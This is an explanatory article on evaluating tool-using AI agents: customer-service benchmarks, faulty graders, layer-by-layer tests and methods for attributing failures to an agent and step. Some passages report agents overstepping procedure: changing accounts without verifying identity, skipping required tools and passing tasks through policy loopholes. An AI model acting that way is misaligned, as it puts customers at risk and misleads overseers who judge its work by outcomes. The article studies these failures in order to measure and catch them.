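| No-User | A ticket stating the problem, and all the tools, including the customer's | Work out the repair and carry it out |
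| Oracle Plan | The correct sequence of tool calls, for both sides | Guide the customer through it |

In the default mode, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42%. In the No-User mode, which removes the customer, they solved about 52% and 67%, gains of 18 and 25 percentage points. The remaining failures in that mode come from reasoning or tool use, because there is no conversation.

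GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both fail many more tasks when they have to work through a customer, but most of their failures remain without one. Out of 100 tasks, GPT-4.1 fails 66 with a customer and 48 without, while o4-mini fails 58 with and 33 without. These results support a weaker claim than the one Barres and colleagues make, that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities".

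Communication accounts for only part of the 18 and 25 points. In the No-User mode, the agent also has less to find out, because the ticket summarizes the problem and gives the criteria for success. The mode also removes any mistakes the simulated customer would have made.

Supplying the correct plan raised both models' scores, and o4-mini gained more from it than GPT-4.1 did. Oddly, a more detailed policy document, with step-by-step workflows, slightly helped the agents in the other two modes but hurt them when they already had the plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that the two sets of instructions confused the models. Oracle substitution assumes that a correct input can only help, but here the effect of one correct input depended on the rest of the prompt.

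Long tasks were hard in both the default and the No-User mode. In the default mode, which includes a customer, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Scores were higher in No-User mode, but the advantage shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones.

These comparisons are all between averages, so they don't show why a particular run failed. To find out, someone has to restore the run and change it, as researchers have since done with failed τ-bench runs.

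### Documents, voices and current scores

In March 2026 Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a bank and a telephone line, and each permits a further comparison.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the bank 698 documents on products and procedures. Some of the agent's tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that fails to find the right page cannot use them. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and recent transactions mean that the agent must cancel it instead.

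The best agent, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks, and no agent scored above 13.4% on pass^4. When Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, the best score was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Because the two top scores come from different models, the 14-point difference does not measure how much perfect retrieval would help either one. Even with the right documents, the strongest model failed about 60% of the time. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent only has to answer a question, GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right under the same conditions.

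Sierra's *τ-voice* moves 278 of the text tasks to the telephone and keeps the same tools, policies and grading. Text models that do not reason before replying complete about 54% of these tasks. Voice agents complete 31–51% with clean audio, and 26–38% when the caller has an accent, interrupts and has noise in the background. The drop between the two audio conditions is easier to interpret than the drop from text to voice, because the same voice agents were tested in both conditions, whereas the comparison with text also changes the model. In a common failure, the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, cannot verify the caller, and so cannot complete any later step.

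Scores on the older tasks have risen a great deal. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks in mid-2025. By March 2026, reasoning text agents scored about 85% across the three original domains. Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* on October 22, 2026, with 80.2%. The banking tasks remain difficult, with a best score of about 37% in a later analysis by Sierra.

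OpenRouter sends requests to the companies that host a model, and it uses the airline tasks to compare those hosts. After it began automatically steering traffic toward the better ones, the tool-call error rate on enrolled models fell from 3.9% to 1.7%. An evaluator who attributed every malformed call to the model would have missed the errors caused by the host.

### Matching calls against a reference

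The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the University of California, Berkeley, grades tool use more directly. In its simplest tests, a model reads a request and some function descriptions and writes a call. The leaderboard has used three kinds of check:

- Structure matching parses the call and compares its parts with a reference. The function must be the right one, the required arguments must be present and of the right type, and each value must be on a list of acceptable values. Nothing runs.
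- Execution runs the call and compares the result with the expected one.
- State checks, for tasks of several turns, compare the simulated system after each turn with the state that the reference calls produce. Since lookups leave no mark on the state, a further check asks whether the model obtained the information it needed.

Structure matching takes little compute and can identify the exact argument that was wrong, which a failed τ-bench task cannot. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *SABER* that the leaderboard's longer conversations follow content fixed in advance and so leave out users who omit details or change their minds.

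Matching against a reference can also reject a correct run. Suppose the reference solution for a passenger's credit opens her customer profile, then the booking listed there, and then issues the credit. If she gives her booking number in her first message, an agent can open the booking directly and issue the same credit. A check that requires every reference call, which τ²-bench offers as an option, would fail this run, even though a comparison of the databases would pass it.

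A grader can just as easily accept a wrong call. Cuadron and colleagues give an example from a τ-bench retail task, in which the benchmark's own reference answer exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. The function exists, the identifiers are valid and the types are right, but the call is wrong because the store's policy says that an exchange must be for a different option of the product.

### Good results by bad routes

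Anthropic advises grading results rather than paths because of cases like the passenger's credit. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises evaluators not to enforce a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

Grading the final state only partly solves the problem, because the correct state also comes from a reference. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Ivan's order may contain a loophole too. The store lets customers switch a pending order to a gift card with enough balance, so an agent might make the switch, cancel the order and return the money to the card. This would please Ivan, but whether it would please the store depends on the purpose of its policy, which graders can't determine by comparing databases.

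The main objection to grading only results is that an agent can reach the right state by an unsafe route or by luck. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a tool called AgentPex to test how often this happens. A language model turns the agent's instructions into a list of rules, and an LLM judge checks recorded runs against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 broke at least one rule.

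Most of the violations were trivial. Of 723 violations in Claude's runs, 449 consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which harms nobody. Other violations matter more. Claude added up prices in its reply 11 times when the rules required a calculator tool, and o4-mini changed an account seven times without verifying the customer's identity. If the caller is the real customer, the run still passes because the database ends up correct, but the same behavior would let a stranger change the account.

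Sharma and colleagues also argue that outcome scores do not distinguish between the three models they tested, since all three succeeded in about 40% of runs. Their sample cannot support this claim, because they selected the runs to give each model a success rate of roughly 35%.

The judge seems fairly reliable, though there is little evidence. People reviewed 13 of the violations it reported in telecom runs and found no false alarms. It is a weak predictor of failed tasks, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who wants to know whether the customer got the right result and whether the agent followed procedure needs both kinds of check.

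An airline could grade the final state and add a few rules that matter whatever the result, such as verifying identity before any change and getting confirmation before any payment. It could let the agent do lookups in any order. Work by Cuadron and colleagues offers some support for watching the calls that change records. They compared the number of such calls in each run with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each one-call difference cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for lookups.

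This contrast arises partly because the grader compares databases, and an unnecessary cancellation changes the database while an unnecessary lookup cannot. A bad lookup may still cause a wrong cancellation, just as last year's policy page caused the wrong refund. The result therefore helps in deciding where to put a safeguard but is of little use for finding where the error began.

### When the test is at fault

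A run can also fail because the simulated customer makes an error. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for such errors. In the airline tasks, 47% of conversations contained at least one, and 13% contained one that made success impossible, such as a request that contradicted the script. The retail figures were 40% and 12%. In telecom, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do and report, they were 16% and 6%. If the 13% airline figure applies generally, even a faultless agent would have scored only about 87% with that simulator.

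The reference answers were worse. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university project that runs agents on public benchmarks, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists faults including wrong passenger details, requests for dates already past, and reference answers that break the airline's policy. Cuadron and colleagues describe a task where the reference answer breaks the policy. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing. The reference answer issues $150, so an agent could pass the task only by breaking the policy.

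The best agent in Princeton HAL's table scores 58.8% on the full set of 50 tasks, not far above the 52% of tasks that have no known fault. The other 41% therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of the agent's mistakes. This comparison doesn't prove that the faults lowered the scores, since an agent can sometimes pass a faulty task.

Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, τ-bench Verified, and Sierra adopted many of their corrections, along with others from Anthropic, in τ³-bench. According to the project's code repository, *tau2 bench*, more than 75 tasks have been repaired. Agents can also be contaminated. In *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton HAL explains that it withdrew some of its results in December 2025 because the worked examples in one agent's prompt included test tasks. Scores from before and after these repairs are not comparable.

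Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a way to add up such faults. Let V₁ be the validity of the tasks, V₂ the match between simulated and real customers, and V₃ the grader's agreement with an independent standard, each between 0 and 1. Then

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of the score, so less than half of it would reflect what the test is meant to measure.

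The formula assumes that the three kinds of fault are independent. If they aren't, the product can be too high or too low, as with the airline's stage accuracies. If each figure is the share of tasks without that fault, anywhere from 25% to 70% of the tasks could be sound. Caban warns only that the estimate will be too high when models from one company write the tasks, play the customer and judge the result, because they share biases. But overlapping faults can also make it too low. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and its three terms are different kinds of statistic, so their product has no exact meaning.

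The values for τ-bench are even less well supported. Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, and applies this figure to the retail tasks too. But leaving the database unchanged is sometimes correct, as it probably is with Ivan's order, and such tasks help catch agents that are too eager to act. Caban bases V₂ on a comparison with real people, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The estimate for V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

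Caban gives no V₃ for τ-bench because the benchmark's grader is a fixed rule. Evaluators usually test a grader by checking whether a second one agrees with it, but a fixed rule has no second grader and always gives the same result for the same answer, even when that result is wrong. For example, a program that accepts any answer containing "Paris" will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Similarly, the database comparison in the certificate task consistently failed the agents that followed the policy.

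Anthropic recommends two easy safeguards: writing a reference solution that passes every grader, and suspecting the task if no agent ever passes it. Neither would have caught the error in the certificate task, because its reference solution passed and careless agents could pass too. Finding the error required comparing the reference answer with the policy. For each banking task, Shi and colleagues had two reviewers who had not written it check the expected final state and work through at least one valid solution by hand. After the main experiments, they audited the recorded runs again, looking for agents that had passed because of a loophole.

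## Testing a production ordering agent layer by layer

Testing an agent through simulated customer conversations is slow, and the outcome can differ each time. Programmers who change an agent's code every day need a faster test, preferably one that also shows which part they broke. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a test in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, for an agent that their company, Lumivate, runs for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. The agent searches the menu, fills and changes a cart, answers questions about products, and places the order once the customer explicitly confirms it.

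### Tests that never call the model

Much of this agent is ordinary code around the language model. Zhang and colleagues divide that code into layers and give each layer its own group of tests, which they call a slice. The main layers are:

- ontology resolution, which matches the customer's words to standard identifiers for menu items;
- intent signals, rules that pick up what the customer is trying to do;
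- routing, which chooses a tool;
- decomposition, which splits a request into smaller goals;
- escalation, which decides whether a request goes to a higher tier of the system;
- safety, which rechecks prices, product codes and allergens;
- memory, which recalls what the agent stored earlier.

Other slices cover code that turns away off-topic requests, screens messages and rewrites the customer's wording.

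A test gives a layer a fixed input and compares the output with a stored one. One safety test gives the pricing code a cart and a price list, and passes if the total and the rejected items are right. Because no test calls the model, the results never vary, and 225 tests finish in 2.4 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for the median live conversation.

The team stored each slice's pass rate as a baseline. The baseline covers 238 tests in 23 slices, all of which passed. These include 13 older end-to-end tests that run separately. When a programmer proposes a change, software reruns the tests and blocks the change if any slice's pass rate falls below its baseline.

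A slice with no tests is scored "null" instead of 100%. Four slices, including routing and memory, have no tests. An ordinary average leaves out empty slices, so a team could keep a perfect score by never testing a layer. The null score makes these gaps visible, but a single test is enough to replace it with a percentage. The slice for language settings has only one test, which Zhang and colleagues flag as too few.

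### Seven planted faults

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the slices locate a fault by breaking one layer at a time and rerunning the tests. They left the safety code unchanged. The numbers of failed tests below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Planted fault | Tests in the layer's slice | Failures in that slice | Failures elsewhere | Change in slice (points) | Change in total (points) |
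|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic check never rejects | 11 | 4 | 0 | −36 | −1.7 |
| Intent signals are empty | 20 | 5 | 5 | −25 | −4.2 |
| Escalation never happens | 16 | 8 | 3 | −50 | −4.6 |
| Message screening allows everything | 19 | 12 | 0 | −63 | −5.0 |
| Rewriting leaves text unchanged | 15 | 12 | 2 | −80 | −5.9 |
| Decomposition returns no goals | 11 | 10 | 4 | −91 | −5.9 |
| Ontology resolution matches nothing | 21 | 20 | 43 | −95 | −26.5 |

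In the first six rows, the total fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the matching slice fell by 25 to 91. The seventh fault caused failures in nine slices and lowered the total by 26.5 points, because many layers depend on knowing which menu item the customer means.

Breaking one layer mostly left the scores on the other layers' test slices unchanged. This is more informative than the drop in the broken layer's own slice, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is expected, since the team wrote those tests to check that layer. The broken layer's slice fell furthest in five of the seven cases.

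In the other two cases, the worst slice pointed to a layer that was working correctly. With ontology resolution broken, the allergen slice failed all six of its tests, but an engineer who started there would have found nothing wrong with the allergen code. With the intent signals empty, the product knowledge slice failed five of its six tests. To trace these failures to their cause, an engineer has to know which layers feed which.

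The test software can also cause failures. In an early version of the experiment, an order placed during one round of tests was still there in the next and made unrelated tests fail, whichever fault the team had planted. The team noticed only when they ran the code with no planted fault twice and got different results.

### How a large fall disappears in the total

If a slice holds n of the N tests and nothing else changes, then

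change in total = (n / N) × change in slice

Suppose the airline has 400 tests, 20 of them about refunds, and a bad update lowers the pass rate on the refund tests by 90 points. Eighteen more tests fail, so the overall pass rate falls by 18/400, or 4.5 points. The size of this drop depends as much on the number of tests in the suite as on the fault. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a menu from Starbucks in Singapore, using only 16 tests, the overall pass rate fell by 6 to 38 points.

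How easily a 4.5-point fall could be missed depends on how much the score varies by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe their smaller falls as "easily lost in run-to-run variance", but their own suite has no such variance. Its baseline is 100%, so a fall of 1.7 points means exactly four newly failing tests. Success rates in live conversations do vary. If the airline runs 400 conversations before an update and 400 after, and about 73% succeed, chance alone can produce a difference of about 6 points in either direction, which could hide a real fall of 4.5 points.

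The total also weights each component by its number of tests rather than by how many customers depend on it. Lumivate has 43 tests for classifying customers' statements and none for routing, though every order may depend on routing. The total can therefore fall only slightly when the agent fails every customer.

*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of masking in a real evaluation. The researchers trained small models on customer-support conversations and scored each turn separately. Training raised the share of successful turns from 20% to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, but the share of exactly correct tool calls fell from 3% to zero. The overall success rate hid this decline because 376 of the 542 turns were text replies, which improved.

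An automatic check on Lumivate's ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, as Zhang, Wang and Lei report in *Catching One in Five* (2026). The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An LLM judge was scoring the same conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but nobody had connected its scores to the check. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* mentions the missed defects as a possible real case of masking, but the check missed them for these reasons, not because of dilution.

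### Faults that nobody planted

Most of the planted faults switch a layer off completely, but real bugs are often partial. After Lumivate's programmers tightened the rule that an order needs explicit confirmation, the agent began to ignore the word "confirm" in about half of the affected conversations. Human reviewers found the problem. No test could catch it because the rule belongs to the routing layer, whose slice is empty. The null value had already shown that this layer was untested.

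Zhang and colleagues also restored two old bugs from the project's history and reran the suite, but no slice's results changed. The suite detected all seven faults they invented, but it missed both of these and had no test for a third real fault. Three real faults are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Planted faults may also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well three models find the root cause of errors in data pipelines. The models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults, but the two sets had no fault types in common. The ten real incidents were almost all logic errors that produced no error message, whereas many of the planted faults were structural. An experiment with planted faults can therefore compare two diagnostic methods, but it can't predict how many real faults either would find.

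Testing layers separately can also miss faults that arise between them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one live agent system for eight weeks. The failures that stayed hidden longest occurred between parts, such as between the stored code and the running copy, rather than inside the complicated parts.

The suite also doesn't test the model, so every slice would stay at 100% even if the airline's supplier replaced its model with a worse one. Lumivate tests the model's behavior in live conversations, which are too slow to run on every change.

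Even for the code it covers, the suite only detects changes from the expected output, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the airline had stored last year's refund policy as the expected output. The tests would pass while the assistant wrongly paid out cash, and would fail when a programmer corrected the mistake.

### Scoring routing before retrieval

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) covers the layer that Lumivate left empty. In the system that Microsoft's engineers worked on for a large company, a router sends each question to one or more specialist agents, most of which search documents. Experts labelled the right agents, documents and answers. The engineers scored the routing first, then scored retrieval only for questions that had reached the right agents, so that a badly routed question would not count against the retriever.

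Testing in this order measures the chance that retrieval is right *given* that routing was, which is the kind of conditional probability that the stage-by-stage arithmetic for the airline required. It also makes the retrieval score harder to compare over time. Suppose the router handles 75 of 100 questions correctly and the retriever finds the right document for 60 of those, or 80%. If a better router handles 88 correctly and the retriever finds the right document for 67 of those, or 76%, the retrieval score falls even though seven more questions get the right document.

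In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Meta researchers Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed list of five tools with an adaptive list, whose length depends on the question. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose it 93.1% of the time from the adaptive list and 87.1% from the fixed one. Over all questions, however, the model chose the right tool slightly more often from the fixed list, 73.3% against 71.7%, as Zhang and Chang (2026) point out in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of 348 studies. These figures imply that the right tool was on the fixed list for about 84% of questions and on the adaptive list for about 77%.

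Microsoft's team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s by working through the most damaging types of error. The team gives no before-and-after figure for the final answers, so the benefit to users is unknown.

### Taking a component away

Testing a layer shows whether it still behaves as before, but not whether the agent needs it. To learn that, researchers remove a component and compare the final results, as Anthropic has done with single lines of a prompt. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with and without tools, each running under two harnesses. In separate comparisons, it adds skills (libraries of written instructions) or a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next.

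Without tools, accuracy fell in three of four comparisons under the harness ZeroClaw and rose in three of four under OpenCode, so the value of the tools evidently depended on the harness. It can also depend on whether one counts correct attempts or problems solved at least once. Under OpenCode, the model Kimi K2.6 made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. With tools, it got 104 of 120 attempts right and solved every problem at least once. Without them, it got 116 right but failed all four attempts at one problem. A user who takes the first answer would prefer the agent without tools, while a user who can check several answers might keep them. Zhou and colleagues also removed the instructions about tools from the prompt, so the shorter prompt may explain part of the difference.

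Adding skills improved accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons. In one case, the agent opened the mathematics instructions on every attempt at a set of science questions. Its accuracy fell, although a component score for loading the skill would have been 100%. Memory helped Qwen3.5-27B under OpenCode but hurt it under two other harnesses. In every version, the agent did worse than the same model answering without a harness.

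Removing one component at a time can make useful components look useless. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports such an experiment on an agent that operates Android phones. Removing the division of the task among several agents lowered the score by 26 points. Removing any other single mechanism made no significant difference, yet together those mechanisms raised a single agent's score by about 12 points. They may compensate for one another's absence, or each may contribute too little to detect on 90 tasks.

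Testing every combination avoids this problem but quickly becomes impractical. Lumivate's 23 slices would have over eight million combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). With a small Llama model on questions that need several lookups, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five together scored 0.177.

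Liu's results also suggest that interactions between components are sometimes a minor problem. Adding up the separate effects of the five components predicted the small model's scores better than a formula that included interactions between pairs. Model size had a clearer effect. Self-reflection lowered the small model's score when it had tools but raised the score of a much larger model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of components made almost no difference.

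### Better components, worse answers

*SchemaRouter* (Cho, 2026) provides the clearest measured case of a better component score leading to a worse result. The system answers questions about materials by choosing databases and then the fields to request from them, such as density or magnetic moment. Cho scored the choice of fields with F1, which combines precision (few unneeded fields) with recall (few missing ones).

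The version that requested as few fields as possible scored 0.75 on F1, and 56% of its answers were correct. The version that also requested related fields scored only 0.59, but 71% of its answers were correct. Both versions chose the same databases. A missing field can make a question unanswerable, while an extra field only uses a few more tokens, and F1 does not reflect that difference. Recall would have been a better guide, but an imperfect one, since requesting every field gave perfect recall but only 70% correct answers. The experiment was a single run on 110 questions, and the model that wrote the answers also graded them.

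That component score rewarded the wrong thing, but a sensible score can also mislead if the test supplies conditions that a real run lacks. Laskar and colleagues gave their models a correct history of the conversation before each turn, and training raised the average share of successful turns across four models from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models had to continue from their own earlier replies, the best one completed 8 of the 77 conversations that required tools, and an LLM judge rated none as fully meeting the customer's goal. The first test could not show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, because it removed those mistakes from the history before the next turn. The second test was probably too strict, because it accepted only tool calls that matched the reference exactly.

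Nobody knows how often component scores and final results diverge. Zhang and Chang found that 222 of the 348 studies they reviewed reported a score for the component, and 31 of those gave no result for the complete task. They looked closely at nine comparisons that changed only the decision rule and kept everything after it the same. In two of them, including Cho's, the component score rose while the task result fell. Zhang and Chang picked the nine comparisons by hand, so two in nine is not an estimate for the field.

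## Asking a model which agent and which step failed

Component tests need material prepared in advance, such as labelled documents, a reference database or a stored output for each layer. A team without this material can still give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which agent made the mistake and at which step.

In 2025 researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions released Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well models identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share one task. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent and step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled step.

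### The earliest decisive step

Let τ be a failed run, and let Z be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Pick a step t, keep everything before it, replace the action at t with a correct one and let the agents carry on from there. Call the new run τ(t). Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ(t)) = 1

and the label goes to the earliest such step,

t* = min { t : step t is a decisive error }

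The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Many runs would have several right answers if the definition didn't pick the earliest step. In the refund run, either this year's policy page at step 2 or a refund tool that checked eligibility at step 5 would have led to a credit. Picking the earliest step gives one answer per run, which makes grading possible, and it favors the step where a mistake began over the later steps it affected. This is still a convention, and an airline might sensibly repair the tool first, because a tool that checks eligibility would catch other mistakes too.

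The definition also depends on what counts as a correct action. If the correction could contain anything, someone could insert the final answer at step 1, making step 1 decisive in every run. So the original action has to be a real error, and the correction should repair only that error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *AgenTracer*. They had a model write the corrections and told it to change as little as possible and not to reveal the solution.

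### Labelling 184 runs by hand

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets of runs in detail. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which an orchestrator directs a web browser, a file reader, a coder and a terminal. Counting each team as one system, there are 127 systems, all built on GPT-4o. The questions come from GAIA, a test of real-world questions that need reasoning and tools, and AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks.

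The CaptainAgent logs average about 9 steps. The Magentic-One logs average 52, and the longest has 130, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. They first divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and finally checked one another's work. This took each of them tens of hours. They worked only from logs that omit some of what the agents saw, and did not rerun the agents with the steps corrected. Each label is therefore an expert's prediction about a rerun, and later researchers dispute some of these labels. Jin and colleagues left out two runs because the labelled step belonged to the terminal, which only executes code that other agents write.

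### Three ways to ask

The Who&When paper tested three ways of asking a model which agent and which step failed. An invented log shows how they differ. A passenger booked three tickets on Monday for $90, $120 and $150. She cancelled the $90 ticket two hours later and the other two on Thursday, and she asks how much cash she will get back. The right answer is $90.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
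| 1 | Planner | Asks for the refund policy and the passenger's bookings |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens last year's policy |
| 3 | Searcher | Notices the date and opens the current policy: cash only within 24 hours of booking |
| 4 | Searcher | Fetches the three bookings, with the time of each cancellation |
| 5 | Planner | Tells the calculator that all three tickets qualify for cash |
| 6 | Calculator | Adds the prices and gets $360 |
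| 7 | Checker | Repeats the sum and confirms $360 |
| 8 | Planner | Tells the passenger that she will receive $360 |

The decisive step is step 5, where the planner misreads a policy that the searcher had found correctly. A checker that compared the total with the policy at step 7 would also have prevented the failure, but step 7 comes later.

With the *whole log at once*, the model reads all eight steps and names an agent and a step in one reply. It can compare the $360 with the policy at step 3, so it has a good chance of seeing that the planner is at fault. But the planner acts three times, so a model that roughly understands what went wrong may still wrongly answer "step 1". In a log of 50 steps, the same agent may act a dozen times or more.

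In the *step-by-step* method, the model reads the log up to step t, judges whether step t contains the error, and stops at the first yes. Judging one action at a time helps with precision, but the model can't take later steps into account. The searcher opens an outdated policy at step 2 and corrects the mistake at step 3, but the model may stop at step 2 because the mistake looks serious.

False alarms of this kind add up in long logs. In the Magentic-One runs, about 15 steps come before the decisive one on average. If the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and the false alarms are independent, its chance of getting past 15 of them is

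0.95¹⁵ = 0.46

so it would miss more than half of such errors before it even reached them.

In a *binary search*, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. Eight steps need three decisions. The first is between steps 1–4 and steps 5–8, and the outdated policy at step 2 may lead the model to choose the wrong half, after which it can't find the error. If each decision is right 80% of the time, the model finds the step in 0.8³ = 51% of eight-step logs. A 52-step log needs about six decisions, so the model finds the step in only 0.8⁶ = 26% of them.

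### From 14% to about half

In the original tests, the whole-log method was best at identifying the agent that failed, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the short and long logs. Some combinations did worse than picking a step at random.

Telling the model the correct answer to the question the agents had got wrong didn't reliably help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 named the right agent in 60% of the long logs when it wasn't given the answer and 52% when it was.

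Those results are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for five closed models that had no special training for the task. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
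| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

These scores rest on very few logs. Every figure for short logs is a multiple of 1/63 and every figure for long logs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test sets evidently held 63 and 28 runs. The usual margin of error for a share p of n runs is

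1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 12 points either way for Terra's 33 correct steps out of 63, and 18 points either way for Opus 4.8's 11 out of 28. Only four runs separate the best and worst closed models on long logs. The table therefore can't rank these five models, though it does show that they are well ahead of the 2025 scores. The long logs in this study also average 29 steps, compared with 52 in the full set. Some of the longest may have dropped out, and those are presumably among the hardest.

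Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the right step in only 10. In the 13 runs where it named the right agent but not the right step, an engineer would still have to search through that agent's actions to find the mistake.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at the task, and that the closed models' lead on long logs is modest. Their figures support the first conclusion among small open models, where a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did worse on short logs than one with 0.5 billion. But the lead on long logs looks more than modest, since the weakest closed model found 7 of 28 steps and the best small model in the same comparison found 3.

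The way a model is asked still affects how often it finds the failed step. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and all three named the right step more often when they went through the log step by step, though the difference was tiny for Luna on long logs.

The advantage of going step by step was much bigger on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then planted an error. Luna found 64% of the planted errors step by step and 33% from the whole log. On the short logs of Who&When, the figures were 32% and 27%. The difference is probably because the steps before a planted error come from a successful run, so they are less likely to cause a false alarm. The Pro runs that Jin and colleagues used are also shorter, at about six steps. A team that tests its diagnostic prompt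 only on planted errors could greatly overestimate how well it works.

### Information that a model holds but does not state

A model that answers wrongly may not have worked out which step failed, or it may have that information but not use it in its reply. Zheng and colleagues tried to tell which by examining the internals of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a model reads a log, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Zheng and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe on them. A probe is a very simple classifier that gives each step the score

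s(x) = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations after rescaling, and w and b are fitted on training logs whose failing steps are known. On a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score. The language model itself stays unchanged.

The probes found the failing step more often than the models' own answers did. On short logs, the probes found 37–48% of the failing steps, depending on the model, while the best prompting method for each model found 11–24%. On long logs, the probes found 18–29% and prompting found 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

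Saying that the model "knows" which step failed overstates this result. The probe learned from labelled examples of failing steps and the prompted model was given none, so some of the gap between them may reflect what the probe learned from the labels about this particular benchmark. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early and that the runs vary little, and a probe could exploit both. Each model also has dozens of places to probe, so choosing the best of them by its score on 28 logs would inflate the result. A fairer comparison would give the prompted model, or a much simpler classifier, the same labelled logs to learn from.

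Jin and colleagues compared the full last-layer activations of failing steps with those of other steps, and found that overall similarity barely separates the two. A trained probe might still tell them apart, because activations that are similar overall can differ consistently along one direction, which a probe can be trained to detect.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the information into the model's reply using a method they call grafting, which works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text the model draws on.

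1. They look for "locator" heads. When the model is about to answer, these heads put most of their attention on the labelled failing step more often than other heads do in the training logs.
2. They look for "writer" heads, which contribute most to whichever step number the model is about to give, right or wrong.
3. On a new log, up to five locator heads vote for the step that gets most of their attention. The researchers then add a signal to the writer heads that pushes the reply toward the winning step's number.

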